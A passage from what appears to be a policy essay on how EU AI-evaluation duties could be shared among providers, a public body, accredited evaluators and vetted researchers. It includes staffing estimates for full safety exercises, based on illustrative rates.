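A combination of testers could work if each test went to a suitable tester. The short common test takes little judgement to run, so providers could run it themselves. A public body would write the questions, including the secret ones, and repeat the test on a random sample of models to deter cheating. Providers of closed models would give the public body a connection to the model so that it could ask the secret questions. The public body could download open-weight models, or ask for an advance copy to get results before the model is published.

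With the invented rates used earlier for the short test, about 47 of the 500 models would need a full exercise. At 60 person-days per risk, this would take about 13 full-time testers for one risk and 51 for all four. Finding 51 qualified people is still hard, but far more realistic than finding the 545 needed to give all 500 models a full exercise.

The AI Office could keep a list of accredited evaluators, as happens in effect under the banking rules, and assign one to each flagged model. Every provider would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was testing. A provider that already had a competent red team could use it if the supervisor approved and an outsider wrote the scenarios. This would need new legislation, and evaluators might not want to join if the office paid much less than OpenAI or Google.

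Vetted researchers could look for problems the common test had missed, such as a model that gives dangerous advice in Maltese or treats one religion's holidays as a sign of extremism. They would need legal protection more than money. Extending Measure 3.5's ban on retaliation and its limit on delaying publication to every general-purpose model would cost small providers very little, because they would mostly just have to avoid interfering with researchers.
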